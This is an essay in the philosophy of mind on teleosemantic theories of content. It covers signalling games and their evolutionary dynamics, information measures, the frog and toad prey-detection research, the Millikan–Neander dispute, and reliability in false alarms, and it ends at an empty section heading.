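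Suppose there is one population of senders and another of receivers, and that everyone uses one of the rules that make a signalling system possible. Let x be the proportion of senders who send signal 1 in state 1, and y the proportion of receivers who do act 1 on signal 1. Such a sender succeeds with probability y, and the other kind of sender succeeds with probability 1 − y. The equation then becomes

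dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1),

and the receivers follow the same equation with x and y exchanged. If 60% of senders and 55% of receivers use the first system, both proportions grow until almost everyone uses it. If the proportions are 40% and 45%, the second system takes over instead. The populations settle on neither only if x and y add up to exactly one, and the slightest disturbance ends that balance. Nobody has to choose a convention, because a chance majority is enough.

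For learning, Skyrms uses urns of coloured balls. The sender has one urn for each state, with a colour for each signal, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, with a colour for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and does what its colour indicates. If the act succeeds, each puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. The chance of sending signal m in state s is therefore

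w(s, m) / Σ w(s, m′),

where w(s, m) is the number of balls for m in the urn for s, and the sum covers all the signals. If an urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, a first success raises the chance of repeating that signal from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4. The players don't need to know that they are in a game, or that there is another player. Skyrms cites a proof that, with two equally likely states, this process reaches a signalling system with probability one. Since the learning takes place within a lifetime, it also bears on whether reinforcement can be a source of functions.

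### How often signalling evolves

In 1996 Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". That is nearly right when there are two equally likely states. Selection then carries almost every starting point to a signalling system, even if the populations include senders who ignore the state and receivers who ignore the signal. Pooling, where everyone ignores them, is unstable because a few signallers would succeed half the time with the poolers, as the poolers do with each other, and every time with other signallers.

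But pooling can survive if one state is more likely than the other. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms supposes that state 1 occurs 90% of the time. Receivers who always do act 1 then succeed 90% of the time without any information. If half the senders always send signal 1 and the other half always send signal 2, a new receiver who responds to the signals will succeed with these senders only half the time. Senders who could help this receiver are too rare to make up the difference.

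A little mutation changes this result. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger calculated that when mutation rates are small and equal in both populations, pooling remains unstable until the more likely state has a probability between 0.78 and 0.79. Above that probability, some populations reach signalling and others don't. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is always unstable.

Signalling can also evolve more easily if the right response to the rarer state is worth much more than the right response to the common one, as it may be when the rarer state is the presence of a predator. For example, if the predator is there a tenth of the time but the right response is then worth nine times as much, a receiver that always acts as if there is no predator does no better on average than one that always acts as if there is. It also helps if individuals tend to meet others like themselves.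 In one of Skyrms's models, the states have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and an individual whose type makes up a proportion p of the population meets its own type with probability p + e(1 − p). Pooling becomes unstable when e reaches about 0.45, at which point even very rare signallers meet each other in nearly half their encounters.

With three states, a population can settle into partial pooling, even when the states are equally likely. The sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 as synonyms for state 3. The receiver responds to either synonym with act 3, and to signal 1 sometimes with act 1 and sometimes with act 2. They succeed two-thirds of the time. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009) found in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* that about 4.7% of starting points led to partial pooling. A mixed population of partial poolers resists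 invasion, because a signaller who uses one of the synonyms to separate states 1 and 2 will confuse too many of the others. When the simulations included mutation at a rate of 1% or 0.1%, every run ended close to a signalling system.

These figures assume unlimited populations. Huttegger and colleagues also simulated populations of fixed size, in which successful strategies are more likely to reproduce and each new copy replaces a randomly chosen individual. The table gives the proportion of three-state runs that ended in signalling or something close to it.

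| Senders and receivers (each) | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

Mutation helps populations escape from pooling but also keeps producing individuals who use the wrong rule. The runs that reached signalling averaged a payoff of about 0.98 with 1% mutation and about 0.90 with 5%. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett 2006) shows that urn learning can also end in pooling when there are more than two states, and that unequal probabilities make this more likely. Skyrms withdrew his claim of moral certainty, but the models still show that signalling can emerge without any prior meaning, and often will.

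### Measuring what a signal carries

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of states. A signal "changes" a probability only in the sense that the state's probability given the signal differs from its probability overall. For each state S, he takes the logarithm to base 2 of the ratio between them:

log₂ [P(S | signal) / P(S)].

Suppose states A and B are equally likely, and a sender produces a certain signal in 90% of A cases and 20% of B cases. The signal then occurs in 55% of all cases, and in 45% of all cases it occurs together with A. The probability of A, given the signal, is therefore 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the probability of B is about 0.18. The measure gives

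- for A: log₂ (0.82/0.5) ≈ 0.71 bits
- for B: log₂ (0.18/0.5) ≈ −1.46 bits.

Skyrms takes this list of changes, ⟨0.71, −1.46⟩, to be the signal's informational content. To find how much information the signal carries, we average the two numbers, weighting each by the probability of its state given the signal:

0.82 × 0.71 + 0.18 × (−1.46) ≈ 0.32 bits.

This average, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would be one bit if the signal made A certain.

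The amount of information a signal carries doesn't depend on whether the signal benefits the sender or receiver. If the sender distinguishes the two states perfectly but the receiver always chooses the wrong act, each signal still carries one bit about the state.

Godfrey-Smith also questions whether content should be a list of changes in probability, since a receiver who has to act needs to know how likely A is now, not how much more likely it has become. He suggests that content could instead be the list of new probabilities, here ⟨0.82, 0.18⟩. Its distance from the truth is −log₂ P(actual state | signal), which is about 0.29 bits if A is actual and 2.46 bits if B is.

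### Why none of these signals can be false

Skyrms thinks that propositional content, the kind that can be true or false, is a special case of informational content. A signal has propositional content if it reduces the probability of at least one state to zero. Its content is then that one of the remaining states obtains. For example, if a signal rules out every state except S1 and S2, its content is *S1 or S2*. The signal in the earlier example rules out no states, so it has no propositional content.

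Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proves that no signal can ever be false on Skyrms's account. A false signal would have to be sent in a state that its content excludes, and its content excludes a state only if the probability of that state given the signal is zero. But Skyrms identifies these probabilities with frequencies in the population, so if the sender ever sends the signal in that state, the probability is not zero. The disjunction problem therefore recurs. When a vervet gives its leopard call on seeing a cheetah, the call is not false, because its content never excluded cheetahs.

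On Skyrms's account, a signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that isn't actual or lowers the probability of the one that is. Our signal therefore carries misinformation whenever the sender produces it in B. But a true statement can also carry misinformation. Someone who knows that it rained only on Monday and says that it rained on Monday or Tuesday may raise your estimate of the chance that it rained on Tuesday, even though the statement is true. Measuring distance from the truth doesn't solve the problem either. If the sender became careless and produced the signal in 60% of B cases, the content itself would change to ⟨0.6, 0.4⟩, so we would have no fixed standard by which to say that the sender was making more mistakes.

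### Functional content

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, keep informational content but add a second kind, which they call functional content. A signal has functional content only if a selection process maintains the system at equilibrium and the receiver responds to that signal differently than to at least one other signal. That content is the state or states whose presence on some occasions when the sender sends the signal helps to explain why the behaviour of both sender and receiver persists.

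They make this precise by comparing payoffs with a baseline, which is what each player would get on average if the receiver did the best single act without any signals. For a signal M and a state Sᵢ, let

xᵢ = P(Sᵢ | M) × (payoff in Sᵢ − baseline)

if both players get more than their baseline in that state, and let xᵢ = 0 if they don't. If the players gain by different amounts, the formula uses the smaller gain. Dividing each xᵢ by their sum gives a list that adds up to one.

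Suppose that the errors in our example come from poor eyesight and that neither player can do better given this limitation. When the receiver gets the signal, it does the act that suits A. The baseline is 0.5, because a receiver without signals could succeed only half the time. In A both players get 1, so the value for A is 0.82 × 0.5, or 0.41. In B they get nothing, so the value for B is zero. The functional content is ⟨1, 0⟩, so the signal represents A and is false when the sender produces it in B.

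Functional content can differ from informational content even when the sender's rule stays the same. In partial pooling, the states always have probabilities ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩ given signal 1. Suppose the receiver responds to this signal with act 1 a proportion y of the time and with act 2 otherwise. With a baseline of 1/3, the functional content is ⟨3y − 1, 2 − 3y, 0⟩ for values of y between 1/3 and 2/3. States 1 and 2 have equal weight if y is 0.5, and state 1 has a weight of 0.8 if y is 0.6. Once y reaches 2/3, the signal represents only state 1.

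This dependence on a threshold can lead to odd results. In another of their cases, there are three equally likely states but only two signals. The sender uses signal 1 for both S1 and S2, and the receiver responds with an act that has a payoff of 7 in S1 and 4 in S2. The baseline is also 4, so the signal represents S1 alone. The signal therefore seems to be false whenever the sender uses it in S2, though the players are doing as well as they can with two signals. If the payoff in S2 were 4.1, the content would be *S1 or S2*, and the same signal would be true. The weights would barely change, from ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ to about ⟨0.97, 0.03, 0⟩. They seem to describe the situation better than the verdict of true or false does.

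Birch's own solution is that a signal's propositional content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where different states produce different signals. In our example, the sender at that equilibrium would produce the signal only in A, so the signal already means *A* and is false when sent in B. Like the causal theorist, Birch appeals to good situations, but he defines them by the dynamics of the population instead of by whether the signal is correct. His proposal also allows signals to have content in a population that hasn't reached equilibrium, which Shea and colleagues' definition does not.

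To apply the proposal to real animals, we have to know which states to include. If we list leopards and cheetahs separately, the vervet's call may mean *leopard* at the nearest separating equilibrium, but if we list only *large cat*, the call is true of both. Birch thinks such difficulties are serious but can perhaps be overcome.

### When interests diverge

Lewis's players always want the same thing. If a sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed, so that in every state the act that is best for one is worst for the other, signalling cannot last. The receiver would use any information against the sender, and the sender could exploit any receiver who responded to signals. At equilibrium, therefore, the sender's signals carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

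Many cases lie in between. In an example from Skyrms, there are three equally likely states, and the payoffs to sender and receiver are as follows:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

At one equilibrium, the sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with act 3. The receiver gets 8, but would average only 5 by guessing between acts 1 and 2. The sender gets 10, but would get only 2 if the receiver knew which state it was. Skyrms calls this deception because the signal always raises the probability of a state that isn't actual. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, and I think he is right. The signal means *state 1 or state 2*, which is true whenever it is sent. The sender withholds which of the two states is actual, but doesn't mislead the receiver about it.

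Shea and colleagues contrast this with a case of real deception. Males are of high or low quality, and can send a signal that lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. Before that reduction, every male gets 2 from mating and 1 from not mating. A female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one, and 1 from refusing. At one equilibrium, all high-quality males send the signal, and enough low-quality males do so that half the signals come from each kind. A female who receives the signal then gets 1 on average whether she accepts or refuses, and she accepts half the time. A low-quality male who signals has an even chance of gaining 1, so his average gain of 1/2 equals what he loses by signalling.

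The signal doesn't change which kinds of male are possible, so Skyrms's account gives it no propositional content. But both sides do better than their baseline only when the male is of high quality, so the signal's functional content is *high quality*. Half of the signals are false. A low-quality male who signals deceives the female if she accepts him, but has only tried to if she refuses. In a similar case, one firefly species copies another's mating signal and eats the males that respond. The signal persists because it sometimes leads to mating, and the predators exploit it.

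Shea and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't cover every case. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a model of costly signalling, both players can end up worse off than if they had never signalled. The signals still match the states, but there is no state in which both players do better than their baseline, so the signals have no functional content. In another case, a signal benefits the sender in one state and the receiver in a different one. The definition then gives one content for the sender and another for the receiver, and Shea and colleagues have no settled view on whether the two share any content.

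### Signals inside one head

Skyrms describes thinking as "just signals running around a very complicated signaling network". He simulated chains, in which one player signals to a second, who signals to a third. The middle player may translate between two codes. He also simulated networks in which a receiver must combine signals from two senders who have seen different things. Simple reinforcement learning succeeded in all of these networks, although in 2008 Skyrms did not yet have a full mathematical analysis of them.

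Birch hopes that we might eventually explain mental representation as a kind of internalised signalling, which would reverse the usual order of explanation. The model gives this hope some support, because neither player needs beliefs or intentions. The assumption of common interest may be more realistic within one animal than between two, since an animal's eyes and legs normally survive or die together.

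It is uncertain how well the model fits a brain. Godfrey-Smith thinks the division between sender and receiver corresponds at least roughly to the division between perception and action in a simple animal. He is less sure that it applies to individual neurons. Memory might count as a message from a present self to a future one, though he thinks the analogy may be weak for some kinds of memory. Shea and colleagues say only that informational and functional content may be precursors of the richer meanings of language and thought.

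The simplest signals also lack two features of beliefs. Beliefs only describe, whereas the signal for state 1, like the hen's food call, could equally well mean *do act 1*. Harms, Huttegger and Kevin Zollman have each proposed ways signals could come to have purely descriptive or purely directive content. Beliefs also have parts that mean the same thing in different combinations. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, argues that combining signals by rules of syntax isn't enough to give them meanings of this kind. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) models more sophisticated receivers, which learn separately from each part of a complex message. Each part then keeps its meaning when the others change or the receiver forgets them. These models show that a signalling game can produce compositional meaning, but they start with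 receivers that are better at learning.

A theorist who sets up a signalling game has to list the states before anything evolves. If every eagle in the vervets' past was also a large, dark shape overhead, the theorist could label the state either *eagle* or *large, dark shape* without changing the payoffs or the history of selection.

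## Which of several linked properties a state represents

Philosophers usually discuss cases like the eagle and the large, dark shape using the example of a frog that snaps at a passing fly. The fly is food, but it is also small, dark and moving, so the state that makes the frog snap could represent any of these properties. Biologists have studied that state, and similar ones in toads, in some detail.

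### What frogs and toads respond to

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports recordings of signals from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. The researchers placed each frog with one eye facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere fourteen inches across. Magnets held small objects against the inner surface, and the researchers moved the objects with a larger magnet outside.

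They found four main kinds of fibre. Some responded to sharp edges, some to moving edges and some to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called convexity detectors, responded to small, dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. A typical fibre of this kind was sensitive to an area about 7° across. It did not respond to a dark square 8° wide that entered this area edge first, but responded well if a corner came first.

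Lettvin and colleagues also waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the convexity detectors did not respond. The detectors responded strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but they also report that a frog will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move, and will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one.

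To study how toads recognise prey, Jörg-Peter Ewert showed twenty common toads black stripes moving around them at a constant speed and counted how often each toad turned towards them. He began with a square 2.5 millimetres wide and made it up to ten times longer, either along its direction of movement, like a crawling worm, or across it. The toads preferred the worm-like stripes, and the longer a stripe was across its direction of movement, the less often they turned towards it. The same horizontal stripe therefore looks like prey to a toad when it moves sideways but not when it moves up or down.

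*Question of Prey Feature Detectors* (Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim, 1978) compared this behaviour with the activity of six classes of cells in the retina and brain. For worm-like stripes, the activity of every class had a correlation of 0.9 with the behaviour. For stripes lengthened the other way, the correlation was 0.9 for T5(2) cells, which are in a visual area called the optic tectum, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for the other classes. No cell responded only to worm-like stripes.

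In a later summary of his research, *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert describes recordings from freely moving toads. The T5(2) cells fired rapidly just before a toad turned towards a worm-like stripe, but only once or twice when the same stripe was turned the other way. After damage to a nearby area that normally inhibits these cells, neither the cells nor the toads distinguished the two orientations. Electrical stimulation of the layer containing the cells made toads try to catch prey when none was present.

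"Small, dark and moving" only roughly describes what sets off prey-catching, because the object's shape in relation to its movement also matters. Ewert found that this effect varied between species.

### Two kinds of indeterminacy

Jerry Fodor imagines an environment in which all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. Frogs there would have benefited equally from snapping at flies and from snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe the function of the frog's mechanism as detecting either flies or small, dark, moving things. If the content of the frog's state depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained that content naturalistically.

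One answer is that two properties can always occur together and still have different effects. Being dark helped a fly set off the frog's visual cells, but the fly's nutrients kept the frog alive. Shea makes a similar point about the size and mass of an object on a set of scales.

This answer leaves open which effects matter, which is a problem even if the properties often occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Neander's example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin. The haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes move to higher ground. The richer pasture there made them healthier and more likely to reproduce. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all these effects. Similarly, the frog's mechanism responded to small, dark, moving things, which led the frog to catch them and get nutrients that helped it survive. Both the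 look of the prey and its nutritional value contributed to selection.

Neander calls contents "low" if they are close to what triggers the state and "high" if they are close to what makes the response beneficial. When the frog is wrong depends on which candidate content is correct. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which brain damage makes a frog snap at something it would normally ignore.

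| Content of the frog's state | Fly | Pellet | Small, dark, edible beetle | Large, pale, edible grub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | True | False | True | True |
| Small, dark, moving thing | True | True | True | False |
| Small, dark, moving frog food | True | False | True | False |
| Fly | True | False | False | False |

### Millikan's answer and Neander's

Millikan holds that the state represents frog food. The state's consumer is the system that moves the tongue, and that system's function is to provide food. Snapping succeeded in the past because there was food where the frog snapped, whether or not the food was a fly. This content refers to a benefit, and philosophers dispute whether such contents describe the world as it is.

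Neander holds that the state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog's eyes and brain respond to how a thing looks and moves, but not to whether it is nutritious, so selection cannot have favoured the visual system for responding to nutritional value. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, but frogs can still misrepresent. Damage to the thalamus, for example, can make a frog try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

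Neander also argued in 1995 that it is strange to say a frog is in error when its visual system is working as it should. She accepted that people often make mistakes without malfunctioning, but attributed this to learning and inference. However, her own theory implies that healthy human vision can misrepresent colours in a contrast illusion, so the fact that the frog's visual system is working properly doesn't show that it represents correctly.

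Manolo Martínez compares the two answers by noting that low content makes the state more likely to be true, while high content makes a true state more valuable. Suppose a frog snaps a hundred times and always catches its target. It snaps at small, dark, moving things 95 times, and 60 of those are food. If the state represents small, dark, moving things, it is true 95% of the time, and each true state yields on average 60/95, or about 0.63, of a meal. If it represents food, it is true 60% of the time, and each true state yields a meal. These figures don't settle whether truth should be frequent or valuable.

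### Food that is not infected

Critics object that Millikan's approach makes contents too specific. An infected fly may kill a frog, and so may a crow standing nearby when the frog snaps. If the content includes everything that past success required, the state should mean something like *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*.

Neander uses the example of a male hoverfly that chases females. The male passes on his genes only if he catches a female who is fertile and survives long enough to lay eggs, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that he misrepresents a female if she is infertile or if a bat is about to eat her.

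Shea's solution to the oxygen problem is to count only conditions specific to the signal. This does not obviously help here, because an uninfected fly, unlike oxygen, is not always present.

Millikan replies that the frog's eyes pick up nothing that carries information about infection or crows. Martínez responds that producers usually can detect such specific conditions, in the relevant sense. If most flies are healthy, the sight of a small, dark, moving thing raises the probability that an uninfected fly is present, just as it raises the probability that food is present. Millikan could require the eyes to distinguish infected food from uninfected food, but they can't distinguish food from pellets either. So a requirement strict enough to exclude infection also seems to exclude food, unless she can explain why the two cases differ.

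Papineau tries to avoid the problem by appealing to specific functions. In 1998 he thought the content of the frog's state was indeterminate, but by 2016 he held that the state represents a flying insect, because catching flying insects is the specific function of the system that responds to the state. Digesting the insect and escaping from crows are jobs for other systems. But Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, asks why the function is not to catch flying insects that aren't poisonous. The frog has no other system for making sure its prey is safe to eat.

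Nicholas Agar thinks that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving frog food, because all of these properties helped cause the mechanism to be selected. His view avoids an arbitrary choice between appearance and nutrition. But the absence of infection also contributed to the frog's success, so Agar needs a reason to leave it out of the content.

Martínez thinks the state represents the natural kind that explains why the properties go together. Flies are small, dark and nutritious because they are flies, so the content is something like *fly*. Artiga reaches a similar conclusion by combining this idea with Millikan's theory, and extends it to representations that don't refer to natural kinds. The proposal explains well why looks are a guide to nutrition, but it is harder to apply to an animal with a varied diet. Ewert's prey category for toads includes beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes,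 and the kind that includes them all may be no more specific than *small animal*.

### The kimu and the snorf

Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan concerns an imaginary species, the kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. They don't know that predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because the kimu on the hill survive.

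Pietroski thinks that B obviously represents red. On Millikan's theory, it represents a place without snorf, because the absence of snorf explains why going there was beneficial. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one in front of it. If we planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. On Neander's theory, B represents red, as Pietroski wants, because it has the function of occurring in response to red.

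Millikan accepts the consequence and says that B means something like *fewer snorf this way*. She argues that we must distinguish the property a state represents from the property that causes it. Otherwise, a tortoise could never think *chow this way*, because it can't see whether something is nutritious. Neander can reply that the tortoise's thought may not be a perceptual state, but she would then need another theory of how the tortoise can think about food.

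Price (2001), who bases her theory of content on a detailed theory of functions, agrees with Millikan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that the content we ascribe to an animal should make its behaviour rational, and that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. But people climb hills just for the view, so wanting to see red seems reason enough. It is also unclear whether the purpose of ascribing content in cognitive science is to make behaviour rational.

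The red flag case does not refute Millikan, because she can agree that the kimu would join the snorf and add that they would be wrong about where it was safe. Her answer is hard to accept because nothing in a kimu's mind seems to concern snorf.

### Living with more than one content

Bergman proposes that we stop looking for a single answer. Philosophers have failed to agree on a theory or even on which content the correct theory should assign to the frog's state. He thinks the best explanation for this disagreement is that the content is indeterminate. Papineau made a similar argument in 1998, and Daniel Dennett also regards this kind of indeterminacy as harmless.

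Teleosemantics would certainly fail if it allowed some kinds of indeterminacy. Saul Kripke pointed out that any finite list of past uses of a word fits infinitely many rules for using it in future. If nothing favoured one rule over another, the word would mean nothing. Bergman argues that teleosemantics avoids this problem because the rule has to help explain past success. The frog's state might mean *food* or *small, dark, moving thing*, but it can't mean *pellet*, since pellets never helped frogs survive.

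He compares the remaining indeterminacy to the vagueness of "bald". The word has no exact boundary, but it clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair, and people still communicate well with it. He also imagines a talking frog that hears a sentence with the same indeterminate meaning as the frog's state. The frog could still use the sentence to decide what to do. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), he concludes that teleosemantic indeterminacy is probably not the same phenomenon as vagueness, but he still thinks a theory can reasonably accept it.

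On this view, the state has several contents with different uses. We can say that it represents food when explaining why snapping is beneficial, and that it represents something small, dark and moving when explaining what the frog can distinguish. But a frog that snaps at a pellet is then wrong according to one content and right according to another. This is a serious drawback, since teleosemantics began largely as an attempt to explain error. Some mistakes remain, such as when a damaged frog snaps at a hand, which is wrong on every content in the table.

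Bergman argues that our beliefs need not be indeterminate in the same way, because we use them in inferences. Someone who learns that a small, dark thing is a pellet will stop believing that it is food but still believe that it is small and dark. A frog has no obvious way to separate these properties.

In "Teleosemantics and the Frogs" (2024), Millikan complains that the large literature on the frog example has spread a simplistic picture of teleosemantics. In *Frogs recognize prey* (2024), Withrington presents a version of the theory that he calls "causal-behavioral".

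### What perceptual science can decide

Neander argues that her answer fits how scientists explain perception. Mainstream theories hold that vision first represents surface features, such as shape and movement, and only later uses them to represent deeper properties, such as being food. If the frog's state represents only food, this explanation seems to be missing its first step. In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Schulte also proposes testing theories of content empirically instead of relying on intuition and concludes that Millikan's theory fits the science poorly.

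Ewert's results give this argument some support. Neither of his stripes was food, so any explanation of why toads preferred one to the other must mention shape and movement. But Millikan can accept that these features cause the state without treating them as its content. Neander needs to show that the scientific explanation requires the toad to represent them, not just respond to them.

Scientists also use the word "represent" in more than one way. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that merely carry information from states whose information an animal can or does use. If carrying information is enough to count as representing, a cell that responds to edges may represent an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture all at once. This use of the word therefore can't settle the dispute in Neander's favour.

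The names that biologists give these cells don't settle which property the cells represent either. "Bug perceiver" suggests a high content, and so does Ewert's description of the T5(2) cells as "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors". But Ewert defines prey by the shapes that toads try to catch, so a cardboard stripe can count as prey. His usage is closer to Neander's view than the name suggests.

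Experiments can still rule out some answers. Researchers can vary shape, movement and contrast separately, as Ewert did, to find out which visible features a low content should include. They can also test whether frogs avoid infected flies that move abnormally. If the frogs do, *uninfected food* becomes a more plausible content, since their eyes would be picking up a sign of infection.

Another experiment could change the value of prey without changing its appearance, for example by making toads ill after they ate a certain kind of prey, so that they learned to avoid it. If their T5(2) cells then stopped responding to that prey, the cells' activity would depend on what the toads had learned about its value as food, which would favour a higher content. If the cells responded as before and only the later motor signals changed, the cells would seem to represent how the prey looks. Appearance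 may not be the only influence on the cells, because Ewert found that they responded only weakly to a worm-like stripe when the toad was not ready to hunt.

Different states in the frog might also have different contents, with earlier ones representing visible features and later ones representing food. Neander would then be right about the earlier states and Millikan about the later ones.

Bergman points out that we want content both to make sense of an animal's behaviour and to reflect what the animal can distinguish. For the frog, the first aim favours *food* and the second favours *small, dark, moving thing*. But even if we knew everything about what triggers a state and why responding to it was beneficial, no experiment could show which aim matters more. An experiment wouldn't settle the kimu case either, since Pietroski and Millikan already agree about what sets off the kimu's brain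 state and why it evolved.

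## Normal conditions and statistical reliability

Even if philosophers agreed that the frog's state represents food, they could still disagree about how often it has to be right. Cockroaches detect moving air with cerci, short appendages at the rear of the abdomen. When the air moves fast enough, certain neurons fire and the cockroach takes evasive action. Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, argues that this firing means something like *there is a predator around*, although this is probably false most of the time. The cockroach may be a real example of the kind of case Papineau imagined with his nervous vervets.

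### What usually happens and what explains success

In Millikan's theory, Normal conditions explain past successes and need not be common. Very few sperm ever reach an ovum, but every sperm that helped to produce later sperm did, so nobody can explain why sperm still swim without mentioning the ovum. Nearly every sperm dies in the female's reproductive tract, but that is not a Normal condition for swimming because it explains none of the successes.

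Frequency still matters in the theory, because a Normal explanation has to cover most past successes, though it need not cover most attempts.

### An alarm that is usually false

Suppose that a small animal runs for its burrow whenever a fast-moving shape overhead sets off an internal alarm. A hawk is hunting nearby 1% of the time. The alarm sounds in 90% of these dangerous moments and, because pigeons set it off too, in 10% of safe ones. Over 10,000 moments, there are

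- 90 alarms in the 100 dangerous moments
- 990 alarms in the 9,900 safe moments.

The probability of danger, given an alarm, is therefore 90/1,080, or about 8%.

Suppose that each run lowers the animal's fitness by 1 unit and each escape from a hawk raises it by 100. The animal gains 9,000 units from its escapes and loses 1,080 from running, a net gain of 7,920, or about 7.3 per alarm. Selection would favour this response even though eleven out of twelve alarms occur when no hawk is there.

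A more reliable alarm could be worse for the animal. Suppose a mutation makes the alarm sound in only half of the dangerous moments and 1% of the safe ones. About a third of the alarms now coincide with danger (50 out of 149), but the animal's total gain falls to 5,000 − 149 = 4,851. Nanay calls this kind of reasoning the "better safe than sorry" argument.

The theories differ on how many of the original 1,080 alarms are false. The table leaves out candidate contents close to the sense organs, such as patterns of light.

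| Theory | What the alarm means | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan, Papineau | Danger | 990 |
| Shea | Danger | 990 |
| Neander | Fast-moving shape overhead | 0 |
| Dretske, if channel conditions exclude pigeons | Danger | 990 |
| Dretske, if they don't | Fast-moving shape overhead | 0 |
| Skyrms | Nothing that could be false | 0 |

Only 8% of the alarms coincided with a hawk, but a hawk was present every time an alarm led to an escape. Millikan and Papineau therefore take the alarm to mean *danger*. Neander's answer concerns only the perceptual state behind the alarm. On Skyrms's account, the alarm rules nothing out, because it sometimes sounds when the animal is safe.

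Millikan's explanation can leave out the false alarms because they played no part in how running saved animals from hawks. A critic might object that they belong in it too, since the habit survived only because they did little harm, but that fact explains only why selection tolerated them.

### Raising a probability and making it high

The alarm raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 8%, but danger is still unlikely. A state can raise a condition's probability without making it likely, and a condition can be likely even when the state lowers its probability. Safety, for example, is still 92% probable after an alarm, down from 99%. If a state represented whichever condition was most probable when the state occurred, and danger and safety were the only candidates, the alarm would mean *safe*.

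The payoffs show which of these demands matters to selection. If running still costs 1 and an escape is worth V, then running at an alarm pays when

V × 90/1,080 > 1,

so V must be more than 12. There are also 10 dangerous moments among the 8,920 in which the alarm is silent. Running during the silence pays when

V × 10/8,920 > 1,

so V must be more than 892. If an escape were worth 1,000, the animal would do best to run all the time and ignore the alarm. If it were worth only 10, the animal would do best never to run.

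The alarm is useful only between these limits, which differ only because danger is more probable when the alarm sounds than when it is silent. An alarm that sounded at random would never do better than the better of two fixed habits, always running or never running. But an alarm can be useful however low the probability of danger is when it sounds, if escape is valuable enough and danger is even less probable when it is silent. Selection therefore requires that the alarm raise the probability of danger, as Shea's notion of correlation also does, but not that the probability be high.

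### Accounts that require reliability

Dretske's strict definition of indication is stronger because it requires a probability of one. Godfrey-Smith's *Misinformation* (1989) describes error as the most persistent problem for informational theories.

The demand for perfect correlation can allow for error if it applies only to the past. A state then represents whatever it correlated with perfectly while learning was giving it control over behaviour, and it can be false only afterwards, in a different environment. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this is unrealistic. Animals make mistakes while they are learning, and they may settle for a rough correlation when a better one would not be worth the effort. Human experts also keep improving for decades, so there is often no point at which learning ends and error becomes possible.

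Dretske's later work seems to rely on a weaker kind of indication, though Godfrey-Smith pointed out in 1992 that Dretske never defined it as clearly as the strict kind. Buckner thinks the weaker kind makes error easy to explain but leaves content indeterminate, because a state correlates to some degree with many things. The animal's alarm, for example, correlates better with shapes overhead than with danger.

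Buckner proposes instead that a state represents whatever it will come to carry better information about as the animal detects and corrects its mistakes. If the animal were learning to tell hawks from pigeons, its alarm could be about hawks even while most of its alarms were false. The proposal therefore requires a tendency to improve but no minimum rate of truth. It doesn't apply to an animal that cannot detect its false alarms, but Buckner intends it for flexible learners and allows that simpler animals may have content of another kind.

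A theorist could also require reliability only under specified conditions, like Dretske's channel conditions. In this case, the conditions would have to include the absence of pigeons. But if pigeons lived everywhere the animal's ancestors did, those conditions never held, so they can't help explain why the alarm exists.

Millikan's theory requires much less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the states must have matched their contents "often enough" for their consumers to benefit. How often is enough depends on the payoffs.

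### Being wrong every time

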